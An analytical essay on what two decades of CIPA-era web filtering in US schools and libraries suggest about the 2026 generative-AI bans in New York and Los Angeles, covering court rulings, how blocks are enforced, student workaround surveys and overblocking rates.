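# What Internet Filtering in Schools and Libraries Predicts About Blanket AI Bans

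## Filtering mandates and the AI bans that resemble them

A web filter is software that checks each request for a web page or service against categories or rules and blocks the forbidden ones. American schools and public libraries have used filters on a large scale since the early 2000s, largely because the Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 (CIPA) made them a condition of certain federal subsidies. Such a law or funding condition is a filter mandate. Many of the same institutions are now deciding how to handle generative AI, which includes chatbots and other systems that produce text, images or code on request. Some have chosen a blanket AI ban, a rule or technical block against all generative AI tools for a whole group of users, whatever the purpose. Universities, employers and the organisers of scientific peer review have also tried versions of this ban.

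Schools and libraries have filtered the internet for more than twenty years, while the two largest school AI bans now in force are three months old. How well the record of filtering predicts the effects of the bans depends on the details of both policies, which are less alike than they seem when both are described as "blocking."

### What CIPA requires

Under the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), a school or library that wants discounts on internet service through the federal E-rate programme must certify that it has an internet safety policy that includes a filter, which the statute calls a "technology protection measure". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wrote the rules that put the law into effect. According to the FCC's guide *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA)*, the filter must block pictures that are obscene, child pornography or, on computers that minors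 use, "harmful to minors".

CIPA takes its definitions of obscenity and child pornography from federal criminal law. It defines "harmful to minors" itself, and the full definition is on the *CIPA* compliance page of USAC, the company that administers E-rate. A picture is harmful to minors only if it appeals to a prurient interest in nudity, sex or excretion, shows sexual acts or genitals in a way that is patently offensive for minors, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for them. A minor is anyone under 17.

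The federal duty to block covers only a fairly narrow set of images. The safety policy must also address "inappropriate matter" more generally, but the school board or library decides what that is. *Internet Safety Policies and CIPA*, a primer for E-rate applicants, notes that the FCC found that social networks such as Facebook fall outside the categories institutions must block. CIPA requires a school to have a filter, but when that filter blocks a games site or a chatbot, it is because a local official chose that setting.

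The filter condition applies to E-rate discounts on internet access, internal connections, managed broadband and basic maintenance, but not to discounts on telecommunications service alone. EduTech, a North Dakota school technology service, says many libraries take the telecommunications discount and forgo the internet one for policy reasons. CIPA also put the filter condition on grants under the Library Services and Technology Act, for which Congress appropriated more than $149 million in fiscal 2002. Libraries received $58.5 million in E-rate discounts in the year to June 2002.

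Schools, unlike libraries, must monitor what minors do online and, since July 2012, must certify that they teach minors about appropriate online behaviour, including cyberbullying. However, the FCC adds that CIPA does not require anyone to track internet use. Both schools and libraries must give public notice and hold at least one hearing or meeting before they adopt the policy.

The law also lets staff disable the filter "for bona fide research or other lawful purposes". E-rate allows this only while an adult is using the computer, but the library grants allow it for users of any age. USAC suggests that a library could meet the condition with a sign-in page on which an adult affirms a lawful purpose. A 15-year-old at a school computer has no such option, though staff can still unblock a particular site that the filter blocked by mistake.

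### The library case

Libraries, patrons and web publishers sued over the library provisions before they took full effect. After an eight-day trial, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania struck down the provisions in its *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) Ruling* (2002). The three judges reasoned that a library offering internet access opens a public forum, where the First Amendment sharply limits the government's power to choose among speakers. Restrictions there must pass strict scrutiny, which means they must closely fit a compelling interest and be the least restrictive method available.

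The court found that filters overblock, blocking material the rule does not target, and underblock, letting through material it does target. No category in any filter matched the legal definitions in the statute. The judges also listed less restrictive methods, such as use policies with penalties, parental consent, unfiltered terminals within sight of staff, and filters that patrons could choose. The government argued that patrons could ask to have the filter turned off. The court replied that many would be too embarrassed or too protective of their privacy to ask, and that unblocking could take days, particularly in branch libraries with few staff.

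The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this ruling by six votes to three in *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), although no opinion had majority support. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for four justices, treated filtering as a collection decision. He reasoned that libraries already leave pornography off their shelves, and courts do not subject that choice to strict scrutiny. A library that wants to offer unfiltered access can still do so without federal money. He thought that one of the gentler methods, close monitoring of users, would be more intrusive than software and would turn librarians into compliance officers.

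Rehnquist wrote that "the ease with which patrons may have the filtering software disabled" dispelled any constitutional worry about overblocking. The government's lawyer had told the justices that patrons would not have to explain their requests. Rehnquist answered the concern about embarrassment by saying that the Constitution does not guarantee access to library information without embarrassment.

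The two concurring justices relied more than the plurality opinion did on adults' ability to have the filter turned off. Justice Kennedy wrote that if a librarian will unblock material or disable the filter for an adult "without significant delay", "there is little to this case". He left room for a later suit against any library that failed to do so. Justice Breyer weighed the burden on speech against the law's aims and found it small, since asking a librarian is no worse than requesting a book from closed stacks or waiting for an interlibrary loan. There was no majority for upholding the law without these two votes, and it is not clear that either justice would have voted the same way if nobody could turn the filter off. *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), a *Cato Supreme Court Review* article named after the case, concluded that most justices seemed to think libraries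 may have to disable filters for adults on request.

Justice Stevens objected in dissent that, even when a filter can be turned off, patrons seldom know what it has blocked and so cannot tell whether asking is worth the trouble. He thought a library was entitled to choose a filter for itself, but he objected to Congress imposing that choice on the 93% of public libraries that did not have filters on all their terminals in 2000. The other 7% did.

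### Two rounds of school AI bans

No federal law like CIPA exists for generative AI. School districts have acted on their own, and they have changed their minds quickly. Mills Rodrigo (2026) recounts in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that the Los Angeles Unified School District banned OpenAI's ChatGPT in December 2022, within weeks of its release. New York City, the country's largest district, blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland followed.

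New York's block lasted about four months. In May 2023 David Banks, then the schools chancellor, was ready to "embrace" the technology, and the city later set up an AI policy office. Los Angeles loosened its restrictions more gradually. Its superintendent said in August 2023 that the district was considering a more permissive policy, and in March 2024 the district launched its own AI-assisted learning platform, Ed. By the 2025–26 school year, according to the trade publication K-12 Dive, students aged 13 and over could use AI tools the district had vetted and approved, once they had completed lessons in digital citizenship and reviewed the rules on responsible use.

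The return to restrictions began with screens in general. In April 2026, the Los Angeles school board unanimously passed a resolution to cut classroom screen use (Langreo and Prothero, 2026, *Nation's 2nd Largest District Moves to Limit Student Screen Use*), and it adopted the resulting limits in June. New York had proposed AI guidelines in March that sorted uses by traffic-light colours. Almost all student use was rated yellow, which left the decision to individual teachers. Parents objected at length, and in June the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, conceded that the draft had "missed the mark". The district paused software purchases in July.

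Both districts restricted AI again on the same day, 2 September 2026. New York announced its restriction at a press conference. In Los Angeles, the news came out at the first meeting of a board committee on AI, when administrators mentioned that generative AI was already unavailable on student devices. They had acted on their own authority, in the spirit of the June vote on screen time. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) describes board members who had believed the previous year's policy was still in effect. One of them, Nick Melvoin, voiced "some discomfort" that the moratorium had not come from the board, though he did not object to the moratorium itself. Parents who had come to demand a moratorium had to rewrite their speeches on the spot.

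### How close the 2026 measures come to a blanket ban

New York's rule bars children in 2-K, the city's programme for two-year-olds, through eighth grade from using any software with student-facing generative AI in the 2026–27 school year. It covers nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the system, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The rule therefore applies to embedded AI, which is generative AI built into another product, such as a reading programme or a search engine. Klein's *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (2026) reports that about 38 education products must lose their generative features on school-issued devices, and that the district will drop any product whose features it cannot switch off. It was still unclear which products those were days before classes began, according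 to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026).

In high school, by contrast, every student takes two 45-minute lessons on AI. Up to 50,000 students, about 5% of the system, may join one of five pilots, in at most five classes per school and with a trained teacher supervising. Students use Quill, a tool for close reading and writing from evidence, for 15 minutes a week, and Edia, a mathematics coach, for 20 minutes. Career courses may also use AI tools. Companion chatbots, which offer emotional or mental-health support, are banned in every grade.

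Gould (2026), in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*, called the rule for younger pupils a "blanket ban" but also listed its exceptions. The label is nearly accurate for those grades, because the rule excludes a whole class of technology. It exempts assistive technology under a disability plan and tools that English learners need. The rule does not cover staff. Teachers may plan lessons with AI, although New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* forbids them to use it for grading, monitoring behaviour, or making decisions about a student's placement or promotion. Above eighth grade, New York runs a very restrictive system of approved tools.

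The Los Angeles ban covers every grade. According to Boyle Heights Beat's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026), software now blocks all generative AI tools on student laptops and tablets in the district, which has an estimated 378,000 students. On those devices, the ban is about as broad as a school measure can be. Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free*, a critical commentary, calls it "even broader" than New York's. But the block applies only to student devices, and teachers keep access on district devices. When the moratorium came to light, the district had no policy on students' use of their own devices, though officials said they could track AI use by anyone logged into a school account. Even on student devices, the block can miss AI embedded in ordinary services, and the district resorted to telling students not to interact with the AI summaries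 at the top of Google results.

Both measures are provisional. An advisory coalition is due to give New York its recommendations in April 2027, and the Los Angeles committee is due to report to the board by the end of the school year. Walker (2026) noted in *A growing movement wants AI out of schools* that candidates for the Chicago school board have been signing a pledge for a three-year moratorium.

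### What supporters want and what critics fear

Safety is the most common concern, and it takes several forms. The AI Moratorium Coalition, an alliance of teachers, students and parents in New York, called the city's policy a "step in the right direction" but wants a complete two-year halt to AI in classrooms. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher who belongs to the same teachers' union caucus as one of the coalition's members, wants high schools included. She cited what is known about chatbots and mental-health crises among teenagers, and called it "really dangerous to ignore the needs of teenagers at this time". Schools Beyond Screens, the parent and teacher group behind the Los Angeles campaign, is more concerned with who controls the classroom. Its founder, Lila Byock, said the two moratoriums showed that people can "reclaim US public schools from corporate influence".

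Privacy is part of the same argument about companies. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said families deserve to know that "their children's data won't be mined by big tech". Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor who studies technology and families, is more measured. She argues that a pause might give schools time to work out what a safe product would look like, because generative AI runs on data and its effects on students are largely untested. "Right now, we're just not even close," she told Klein (2026) for *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*.

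New York's officials write at most length about the goal of students learning to think. On its policy page, the district warns that generative AI can make it easier for students to "bypass thinking they need to do themselves". Cheating was an obvious worry in 2022, when a chatbot could suddenly complete many homework assignments from a simple prompt, and it remains one. In an NPR/Ipsos poll that Walker cites, 55% of teachers said students mostly use AI as a shortcut to avoid work, and 57% said it makes it harder to gauge what students know. Yet neither the mayor's announcement nor the policy page gives cheating by students as a reason for the ban. Officials describe the concern there as one about thinking, which may be the better way to put it when the student is nine.

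Critics object to the bans for different reasons. Jean-Claude Brizard, who heads the education nonprofit Digital Promise, called New York's move a "knee-jerk reaction" and expects better-off children to learn AI at home while poor children go without. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's schools, worries about losing tools that help students with special needs and English learners. New York's exceptions partly address her concern, depending on how broadly schools interpret them. Keri Rodrigues of the National Parents Union called the move a "political mess", complaining that officials had promised families a say and then presented them with a finished policy.

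Victor Lee, who studies AI in education at Stanford, doubts that an AI ban can be carried out at all. Predictive text, translation and slide design now run partly on generative models, and he expects "weird, unexpected edge cases" that nobody considered when writing the rule. Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group that favours caution on AI, calls this a "lazy argument" for not trying. She thinks the policy is too weak because its screen-time limits above second grade are only recommendations and high schoolers will serve as "guinea pigs" in the pilots.

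### What an inference from filters to AI needs

Evidence about filters helps predict how AI bans will work only to the extent that the same actors face the same incentives and the institution has the same means of enforcement. Filters and AI bans match closely in some of these respects but not in others.

The comparison between filtering mandates and AI bans is strongest for the people and institutions involved. Both policies apply to the same districts and the same kind of student, using a laptop or tablet whose settings the school controls. Research on circumvention, which means defeating a block on the institution's own network, devices or accounts, should carry over with little change. The comparison is weaker for suppliers. AI companies and their customers sell reading programmes to schools, so a district as large as New York can tell a vendor to remove a feature or lose the contract,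 and Clancy counts on this pressure. Schools had no such hold over the sites they filtered, because the sites that CIPA targets were not selling them reading programmes.

Web filters and AI bans create different incentives for schools and students. A school that turns off its web filter risks its E-rate discount, while a school that lifts an AI ban loses no federal money. This is probably part of why filters have lasted two decades and New York's first ChatGPT block was lifted within months. Pressure from organised parents may now partly substitute for that financial risk; Mills Rodrigo thinks any rollback will almost certainly meet organised opposition. Students can often do without a blocked website, but a student refused a chatbot still has a graded assignment to finish. AI bans are therefore likely to give students a stronger incentive for displacement, which means moving blocked activity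 to devices, accounts or places that the block does not reach. Displaced school or office work counts as unapproved use if it is done with AI tools the institution has not sanctioned. Employers often call this shadow AI.

Schools can enforce both policies on their laptops in much the same way, through software and settings, but the policies handle exceptions differently. The Supreme Court upheld CIPA in libraries in 2003 on the understanding that an adult could ask for the filter to be turned off and promptly get a yes. New York's AI rule makes exceptions by category, for a disability plan or a career course, so a seventh-grader with a different good reason has nobody to ask. The 2003 ruling does not settle how a court should view that restriction, because it concerned public libraries and relied on adults' ability to have the filter turned off.

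The largest difference is that a filter limits what users see, while an AI ban also aims to control how work is produced. The two policies overlap when a ban keeps a companion chatbot away from a twelve-year-old. A library that wants no pornography on its terminals has succeeded once its terminals show none, whatever its patrons look at later. But even if a school's blocking software works perfectly, a student can draft an essay with a chatbot on her own phone in the evening and hand it in the next morning. A ban that only moves chatbot use outside school still achieves part of its purpose by limiting exposure during the school day, but that shift can completely defeat its purpose for work done at home.

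## How a block is enforced and how users get around it

When a student tries to open a chatbot on a school laptop, the school can block the request at five points: the lookup of the site's name, the school's network, filtering software on the laptop, the browser's settings, and the account the student has signed in to. A school can use one of these blocks or all of them. They cover different devices and places, so a student who gets past one may still be stopped by another.

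### Where a school can stop a request

The laptop first looks up the site's numerical address in a directory called the Domain Name System (DNS). A school that runs its own directory server can set it to withhold the addresses of forbidden sites, or to send the browser to a notice instead. This costs little and covers any phone or laptop that relies on the school's server. But a lookup contains only the site's name, so the school must block the whole site or none of it. The block also fails when a device gets its addresses from another directory, which many browsers can do over an encrypted connection.

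Once the laptop has an address, it sends its request through the school's network. A filter there compares the destination with a list, usually a commercial one, that sorts sites into categories such as gambling, social media or AI tools. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the filter can normally identify the site but not the page or what a student types. Some schools install a certificate on their own laptops so the filter can decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again.

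Category lists work badly for new sites, which have no category yet, and for sites reached through an intermediary. A web proxy fetches other sites for its visitors, so the network filter registers only the visit to the proxy, not what the student reads through it. A virtual private network (VPN) does much the same for all of a device's traffic, using an encrypted tunnel. A student whose phone can act as a hotspot needs neither, because the laptop can go online without using the school's network.

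Hotspots are one reason to put filters on managed devices, meaning the laptops, tablets and phones whose settings a school controls. A filter on the device can check requests over any connection, including the one at home. Los Angeles enforces its AI ban this way. According to the nonprofit newsroom LAist, district leaders said a web filter called Lightspeed stops students using district Chromebooks from opening any site or app categorised as an AI tool, and that tablets have a comparable filter.

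Filtering software installed on devices works only on those the school manages, and only as long as students cannot remove it. In the autumn of 2013, the Los Angeles school district began handing out iPads under a plan to give one to every student. Within weeks, students at several schools had removed the restrictions and were browsing freely, and the district stopped letting students take the tablets home.

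Administrators can also use browser settings to control which extensions students add, block private windows, force a search engine into safe mode, and turn off built-in AI features. Students can get around these settings by installing a second browser, if the laptop allows it. New browser features also remain available until the administrator finds the setting for them.

The last place to enforce a block is the user's account. Companies such as Google and Microsoft let a school choose which of their services work for which accounts, so an administrator can turn off a chatbot for seventh-graders and leave it on for their teachers. Account settings can apply even on devices the school does not own. In Los Angeles, the software keeps blocking AI when a student signs in to a district profile on a personal laptop. But the block ends when the student signs out or uses a personal login, and turning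 off a service sometimes removes less than an administrator might expect. According to Google's help page *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users*, people whose school or employer has turned off the Search service can still get AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above the results, because Google treats them much like users who have not signed in.

The five layers overlap, so a method that defeats one often fails at the next. A VPN may hide traffic from the network filter, but a student cannot install one on a well-managed laptop. None of the five layers covers a personal phone using mobile data and a personal login.

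### How many students get past filters

The most useful figures on school filters come from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit that campaigns for civil liberties online. *Out of Step* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2025) reports CDT's surveys of 1,006 teachers of grades 6 to 12, 1,316 students in grades 9 to 12, and 1,028 parents. All three surveys ran online between June and August 2024 and asked about the school year that had just ended. CDT set quotas and weighted the answers to make each sample match its national population on the main demographic traits. This is a respectable design, but people who answer online surveys may still differ from those who do not.

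CDT told respondents that filtering could happen on school devices, on a student's own device while it used the school network, or in a school account. 97% of teachers and 95% of students said their school filtered or blocked content, but only around four in ten of each group said the blocking applied to personal devices.

In the slides for CDT's *Out of Step* (2025), three-quarters of the 977 teachers who reported filtering at their schools said that students had used workarounds, and 62% of the 1,248 students who reported filtering said they had done so themselves. The slides also break both figures down by frequency.

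| Workarounds in the 2023–24 school year | Teachers, about their students | Students, about themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Six times or more | 29% | 18% |
| Three to five times | 28% | 20% |
| Once or twice | 18% | 24% |
| Never | 15% | 36% |
| Not sure | 10% | 2% |

News coverage picked up the teachers' figure, which is easy to misread. Three-quarters of teachers knew or believed that some of their students had got around the filter. A high school teacher may have more than a hundred students and could answer yes because of just one. The students' 62% is the better estimate of how many students do it, though teenagers may hide or exaggerate rule-breaking in a survey.

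The 62% figure includes everyone who used a workaround at least once in a year. Six in ten students either never used one or did so only once or twice. CDT labels the top group "often", but that group starts at six times a year, or once every six weeks in a school year of about 180 days. Some of these students may have used workarounds daily, but the categories don't show how many.

CDT concluded on its slides that workarounds make filters "ineffective". The Markup's *Online Censorship In Schools Is ‘More Pervasive' Than Expected, New Data Shows* quotes a more careful version from Elizabeth Laird, the lead author, who said the results raise a "fundamental question" about whether filters do more harm than good. The survey did not measure how many forbidden requests the filters stopped, or how many of the students who made them reached the same material anyway, and both figures are needed to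 call filters ineffective. For example, a student who twice used a proxy to reach a games site may have met the block page on fifty other days and given up.

It is also unclear what students counted as a workaround. CDT asked about it in general terms, and a student might have had in mind a VPN, a friend's hotspot or her own phone. The Markup interviewed Aleeza Siddique, a 15-year-old in Northern California who avoids her school Chromebook and does her homework on a personal laptop, away from the school's Wi-Fi, whenever she can. Strictly speaking, this is displacement rather than circumvention because she has not defeated any control, but she could reasonably have answered yes to CDT. Most students also said that filters had blocked material they needed for an assignment, so not all those who used workarounds were after games or pornography.

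*Schools Still Swatting Anonymous Proxy Usage* (Schaffhauser, 2014) reports an older survey of 250 school IT staff in the United States and Britain. It is weaker evidence about students but more informative about the people who maintain filters. Two in five respondents were spending more time dealing with proxy sites than a year earlier, and one called the work a "cat and mouse game". About two-thirds said they found and blocked a new proxy within a few hours, while a third took from a few days to a week or more.

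The survey came from Bloxx, a company that sold web filters, and its first recommendation was a filter that could identify proxies in real time. Bloxx is also the source of the claim that thousands of new proxy sites appeared every week. I would put more weight on the finding that almost a third of the IT staff said proxies were "not a problem", because that answer did not suit Bloxx. The survey's figures are reports from staff who were trying to stop proxy use and were potential Bloxx customers, so they don't measure the rate of student use.

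The 2013 iPad case is even weaker evidence of how often students get around blocks. It shows that students can defeat a poorly secured control on a managed device very quickly and that word of the method spreads, but not what share of students with better-protected laptops would try or succeed.

Harvard's Berkman Center estimated in 2010 that no more than 3% of internet users in countries with heavy government filtering used circumvention tools, and that the real number was probably well below that. Although the press was writing a good deal about specialised tools such as Tor and Freegate, simple methods were the most popular among people who did circumvent. Of the 11 tools with at least 250,000 monthly users, seven were plain web proxies, three were tools designed to resist blocking, and one was a VPN. People in these countries who searched for ways around the filters mostly typed generic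 words such as "proxy".

The 3% estimate for people using tools to get past national filters would be a poor forecast for an American high school. A national filter covers people's homes and phones as well, so getting past it takes a special tool, while a student can often switch to another connection. Many people under a national filter may also have local alternatives to the blocked sites and little wish to look elsewhere. VPNs are also much easier to use now than in 2010. But some of the gap between 3% and 62% comes from what the researchers counted. Berkman estimated how many people were using the tools, while CDT asked students whether they had used any workaround in a year.

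There is good evidence that some students get around filters, and fair evidence that most American high school students did so at least once in 2023–24. There is no comparable evidence that most of the activity schools try to block takes place through workarounds on school equipment. Most students reported that they rarely or never get around filters, which suggests otherwise.

### What a category list can do about a chatbot

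A well-known chatbot is easy for a web filter to block because it has a stable address and the companies that compile category lists know about it. In mid-2024, 35% of the teachers in the CDT survey said their school blocked access to ChatGPT or other generative AI for schoolwork, compared with 73% for social media and 92% for explicit material.

Only 14% of the same teachers said their school's written rules forbade generative AI on every assignment. Another 18% said the rules generally forbade it but let a teacher allow it for a particular assignment. The second kind of rule is awkward to enforce with a filter, because a teacher who wants to use a chatbot for one lesson needs someone to unblock it for her class and then block it again.

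A filter can restrict a site by time of day more easily than by what a student uses it for. A student who asks ChatGPT why leaves are green and a student who asks it for 800 words on *Macbeth* both send encrypted text to the same address. LGfL, which provides filtered internet to British schools, explains in *How does AI fit in with Filtering?* that its filters can allow or block ChatGPT but cannot stop an individual question or an unsuitable answer. A school can add monitoring software that captures more of what students type, though LGfL warns that monitoring "cannot prevent anything".

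Software inside the browser can in principle go further and assess the conversation itself, because it can read the page after decryption. A school that uses such software has to process everything its students write to a chatbot, even though many parents support the policy for privacy reasons.

LGfL's own solution is to block the AI category by default and then open services that a school has assessed for risk. How selective a school can be depends on how the supplier of a service has arranged its addresses. Microsoft uses one address for the business and education version of its Copilot assistant and another for the consumer version, so a school can allow the first without the second. If a company runs both versions at one address, the school would have to separate them by account.

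A category list therefore works well for banning all AI tools, or all except a short list of approved ones, but it cannot enforce a rule that students may use AI to brainstorm and not to draft. This may be one reason why districts that want a technical control end up with something close to a blanket ban, even when their officials would accept some uses.

Blocking by category also lets the filter company decide part of the policy. In Los Angeles, the ban on district Chromebooks covers whatever Lightspeed has placed in its AI category. The court that heard the CIPA case in 2002 found that no vendor's pornography category matched the definitions in the law. AI probably has more borderline cases. A homework-help site that has added a chatbot could stay in an education category for months, and an old-fashioned grammar checker could be classified as AI.

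### AI inside products the school already uses

Embedded AI often has no separate address to block. If a reading programme uses a language model to write its hints, the hints come from the same company as the stories and quizzes, and usually over the same connection. Blocking that connection would also block the stories and quizzes, so the school needs the supplier to switch the AI feature off.

New York chose to enforce its block through its contracts. According to Chalkbeat, the 38 programs that must lose their AI features all have citywide contracts. The mayor said "more than 38" in the transcript of *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026).

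The city did not publish the list, but Ailish Brady, an education adviser to the mayor, named two products. One was Amira, a digital reading tutor used at 222 schools. The other was the digital version of a reading curriculum from the publisher Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, the most popular of the three that the city requires its schools to choose from. She said both would turn off their AI. The publisher replied that its elementary curriculum, *Into Reading*, had no student-facing AI to begin with. Amira's maker said it had asked the Education Department what the policy would mean for its product.

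In this exchange, eight days before the start of the school year, the city and its supplier disagreed about whether a product in daily use contained what the city was banning. Much of the work of enforcing a ban comes before anything is switched off. The difficulty may be the term "student-facing." A program can use a model to score a child's reading aloud, or to choose the next exercise, without showing the child a sentence the model wrote, and it is not obvious whether that counts as student-facing. Chalkbeat found it unclear how officials would determine that a company had removed enough AI.

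Officials admitted that they had little hard data on how much AI the city's 1,600 schools were using, so there was little to check the results against. They declined to release their survey on the question. They also set out no clear way to enforce the policy. The mayor said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to carry it out. Michael Mulgrew, who leads the teachers' union, feared that schools and individual teachers would have to work out "after the fact" whether their software complied.

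Los Angeles started with the device rather than the contract, so it ran into embedded AI where students would see it most often, at the top of Google results. A category filter cannot block Google's summaries by address without also blocking Google. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that rates media for children, found in a July risk assessment that schools and parents could turn off Google's Gemini chatbot but not the AI answers in Search. So in September, Los Angeles could only ask its students not to use the summaries.

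In August, Google switched on Gemini for many schoolchildren in Google Classroom, its platform for assignments. Common Sense Media's *What to Know About Google Turning On Gemini for Schools* explains that this affected only schools that had already given students the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook, but that several administrators learned of the change only afterwards. On 3 November, after an outcry, Google reversed the default. Gemini and Google Search will both stay off in school accounts until an administrator turns them on. ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026) reports that a school that opts out of the AI tools will also lose Search for its students. Radar Digital's *Google will block Search in schools that refuse AI* (2026) adds that the arrangement starts in 2027 and that neither of the two planned Search modes removes AI completely.

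Google said that schools should have control over AI in their classrooms. In one sense they now have more control, because nothing comes on without a decision. But Google does not offer districts a search engine without AI. New York's plan relies on a big customer's power to make a supplier remove a feature, but Google is by far the largest supplier of education technology to American schools and can set conditions of its own.

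According to *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026), the Los Angeles school district said within a week that it was reviewing the announcement. On 27 November, *Los Angeles Schools Block Google AI Features Amid Growing Concerns* (Cohen, 2026) reported that the district had temporarily disabled the AI summaries on school-issued devices and that districts elsewhere were considering other search engines. If that is right, either Google has added a control that did not exist in July or the district's software is hiding the summaries after they arrive. With the second method, the district would have to check that the block still worked whenever Google redesigned the page.

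### Models that run on the device

All the network controls depend on a student's question travelling to a company's computers, but some models can now run on the student's own device. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained network, and the smaller ones run on an ordinary laptop or a recent phone. After the download, the model works without a connection, so there is no lookup to refuse, no destination to categorise and no account to restrict. Some phones and browsers also come with a small model built in or download one in the background.

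On a managed laptop, the school can still stop students from installing software and turn off the browser's own model. Cheap school Chromebooks also tend to have too little memory to run a useful model at a tolerable speed. On a student's own computer, the school has no technical control. Running a model locally is probably a minor route for now, because a much better chatbot is available free on a student's phone, and the history of circumvention suggests that people prefer whatever takes the least effort. It would matter more if schools or governments closed the easier routes.

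### Leakage and upkeep so far

The two large bans are three months old, and the public record consists mostly of opinions and disputes with suppliers. In September, Tech Brew's *No bots before high school* said it was too early to tell whether districts enforce such bans well or whether the bans improve learning. In October, EdSource's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) described mixed reactions among experts and students in Los Angeles. These accounts don't measure how often users get around the block in either city.

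Good measurements may take time. New York has not published a baseline, so even an honest count next spring would have little to be compared with. Los Angeles is better placed. Its interim chief information officer, Douglas Le, said that Lightspeed can record students' app use "to the second", and the district plans to share screen-time data with families, teachers and the board. But these logs cover only district devices and accounts. They could show how often students try to open a blocked chatbot and whether the attempts decline over the year, but not whether students gave up or switched to their phones.

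The history of filtering suggests that many students with managed laptops will get to a chatbot at some point in the year, mainly through simple means such as a new site that the blocklist has missed. Most will do so only a few times, but a smaller group will do it regularly. This guess could be too low, because students may have a stronger reason to reach a chatbot that can help with work due tomorrow than to reach a games site. It could also be too high if students find it easier to wait until they are home.

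AI bans already look harder to maintain than web filters. Blocking proxies was tedious, but it was a single kind of task that schools could share. When a filter company adds a new proxy or chatbot to its list, all its customers benefit. Nobody yet maintains a similar list of reading-tutor programs that have added a language model, so each district has to ask its own suppliers, and ask again when the products change.

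New York has started to build this work into its purchasing. The department's IT, legal and contracts teams now do an additional review of any new request for education software under $25,000, which principals can buy directly from a vendor. A deputy chancellor warned principals that the reviews would "take some time". The reviews may catch AI in products that schools are about to buy, but they do less about products schools already have, because the makers can add a feature overnight, as Google did in August.

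## What gets blocked by mistake

Published estimates of how often web filters block the wrong pages range from about 1% to 99%. Filters vary in quality, but most of this gap comes from differences in what researchers counted and which pages they thought a filter should block. The same confusion can easily arise in debates about AI bans.

### Three error rates

The overblocking rate is the share of harmless pages that a filter blocks. The underblocking rate is the share of target pages, such as pornography, that it lets through. The wrongly blocked share is the proportion of blocked pages that should have got through.

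The share of a filter's blocks that are mistakes depends heavily on how rarely people request the targeted material. Suppose a filter blocks every pornographic page and 1% of everything else. In a library where half of all requests are for pornography, 99% of its blocks are correct. In a classroom where nobody looks for pornography, all of the same filter's blocks are mistakes.

In symbols, let o be the overblocking rate, u the underblocking rate, and p the share of requested pages that are targets. Then:

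wrongly blocked share = o(1 − p) ÷ [o(1 − p) + (1 − u)p]

As p approaches zero, the last term does too, and the wrongly blocked share approaches 100% for any filter that makes mistakes.

### Health pages and pornography

The best-known measurement comes from Richardson, Resnick, Hansen and colleagues (2002), in *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, a study for the Kaiser Family Foundation published in the medical journal JAMA. They ran the kinds of searches a teenager might make, sorted the results, and identified 2,467 pages of health information and 516 of pornography. They then tested seven filtering products at different levels of strictness.

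The percentages below are averages across the products. The page counts and the last column follow from them by arithmetic.

| Setting | Health pages blocked | Pornographic pages blocked | Wrongly blocked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 1.4% (about 35) | 87% (about 449) | about 7% |
| Strictest | 24% (about 592) | 91% (about 470) | about 56% |

A school that moved from the loosest setting to the strictest would block about 21 more of the pornographic pages and about 557 more of the health pages. That is a bad trade unless a single pornographic page does more harm than the loss of about 25 pages of health information. KFF's own summary, *See No Evil* (2002), concluded that filters can block pornography without significantly impeding health searches, except at their most restrictive settings.

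Even at their loosest setting, the products blocked about 10% of health pages for some searches on sexuality, compared with an average of 1.4%. A teenager with a question about sex may well run into the filter, even if one looking up a sports injury would hardly notice it.

### How 97% of blocks can be wrong

A year later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an online civil liberties group, and the Online Policy Group published a study that seems to contradict this fairly mild result. EFF (2003) searched the web for topics that state curricula required schools to teach, and ran the 973,215 resulting pages through two filters popular with schools, N2H2's Bess and SurfControl. The researchers took an evenly spaced sample of the blocked pages and asked whether a court would find that CIPA required each block. Of the pages they could open, only 3 of the 294 blocked by N2H2 and 9 of the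 324 blocked by SurfControl met that test, so 97% to 99% of these blocks fell outside CIPA's criteria.

The rarity of pornography explains much of the contradiction. More than a sixth of the pages in the JAMA comparison were pornographic because the researchers had searched for pornography. Searches for the water cycle or the causes of the Civil War turn up very little of it. If 5 pages in 10,000 were pornographic, a filter with the loosest setting's error rates would block four or five of them and about 140 of the others, so 97% of its blocks would be wrong.

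| Share of pages that are pornographic | Wrongly blocked share, loosest setting | Wrongly blocked share, strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| 17% (the JAMA comparison) | 7% | 56% |
| 1% | 61% | 96% |
| 0.05% (5 in 10,000) | 97% | 99.8% |

Five in 10,000 is only an illustration, but it is roughly the right size. N2H2 blocked 3.24% of the curriculum pages, and about 1% of the blocked pages met CIPA's test, which comes to roughly 3 in 10,000 curriculum pages. The same calculation for SurfControl gives about 1 in 10,000. Neither figure includes pages that met the test but weren't blocked. The illustration also assumes that filters block ordinary pages as often as health pages, but the real rate for ordinary pages could be higher or lower.

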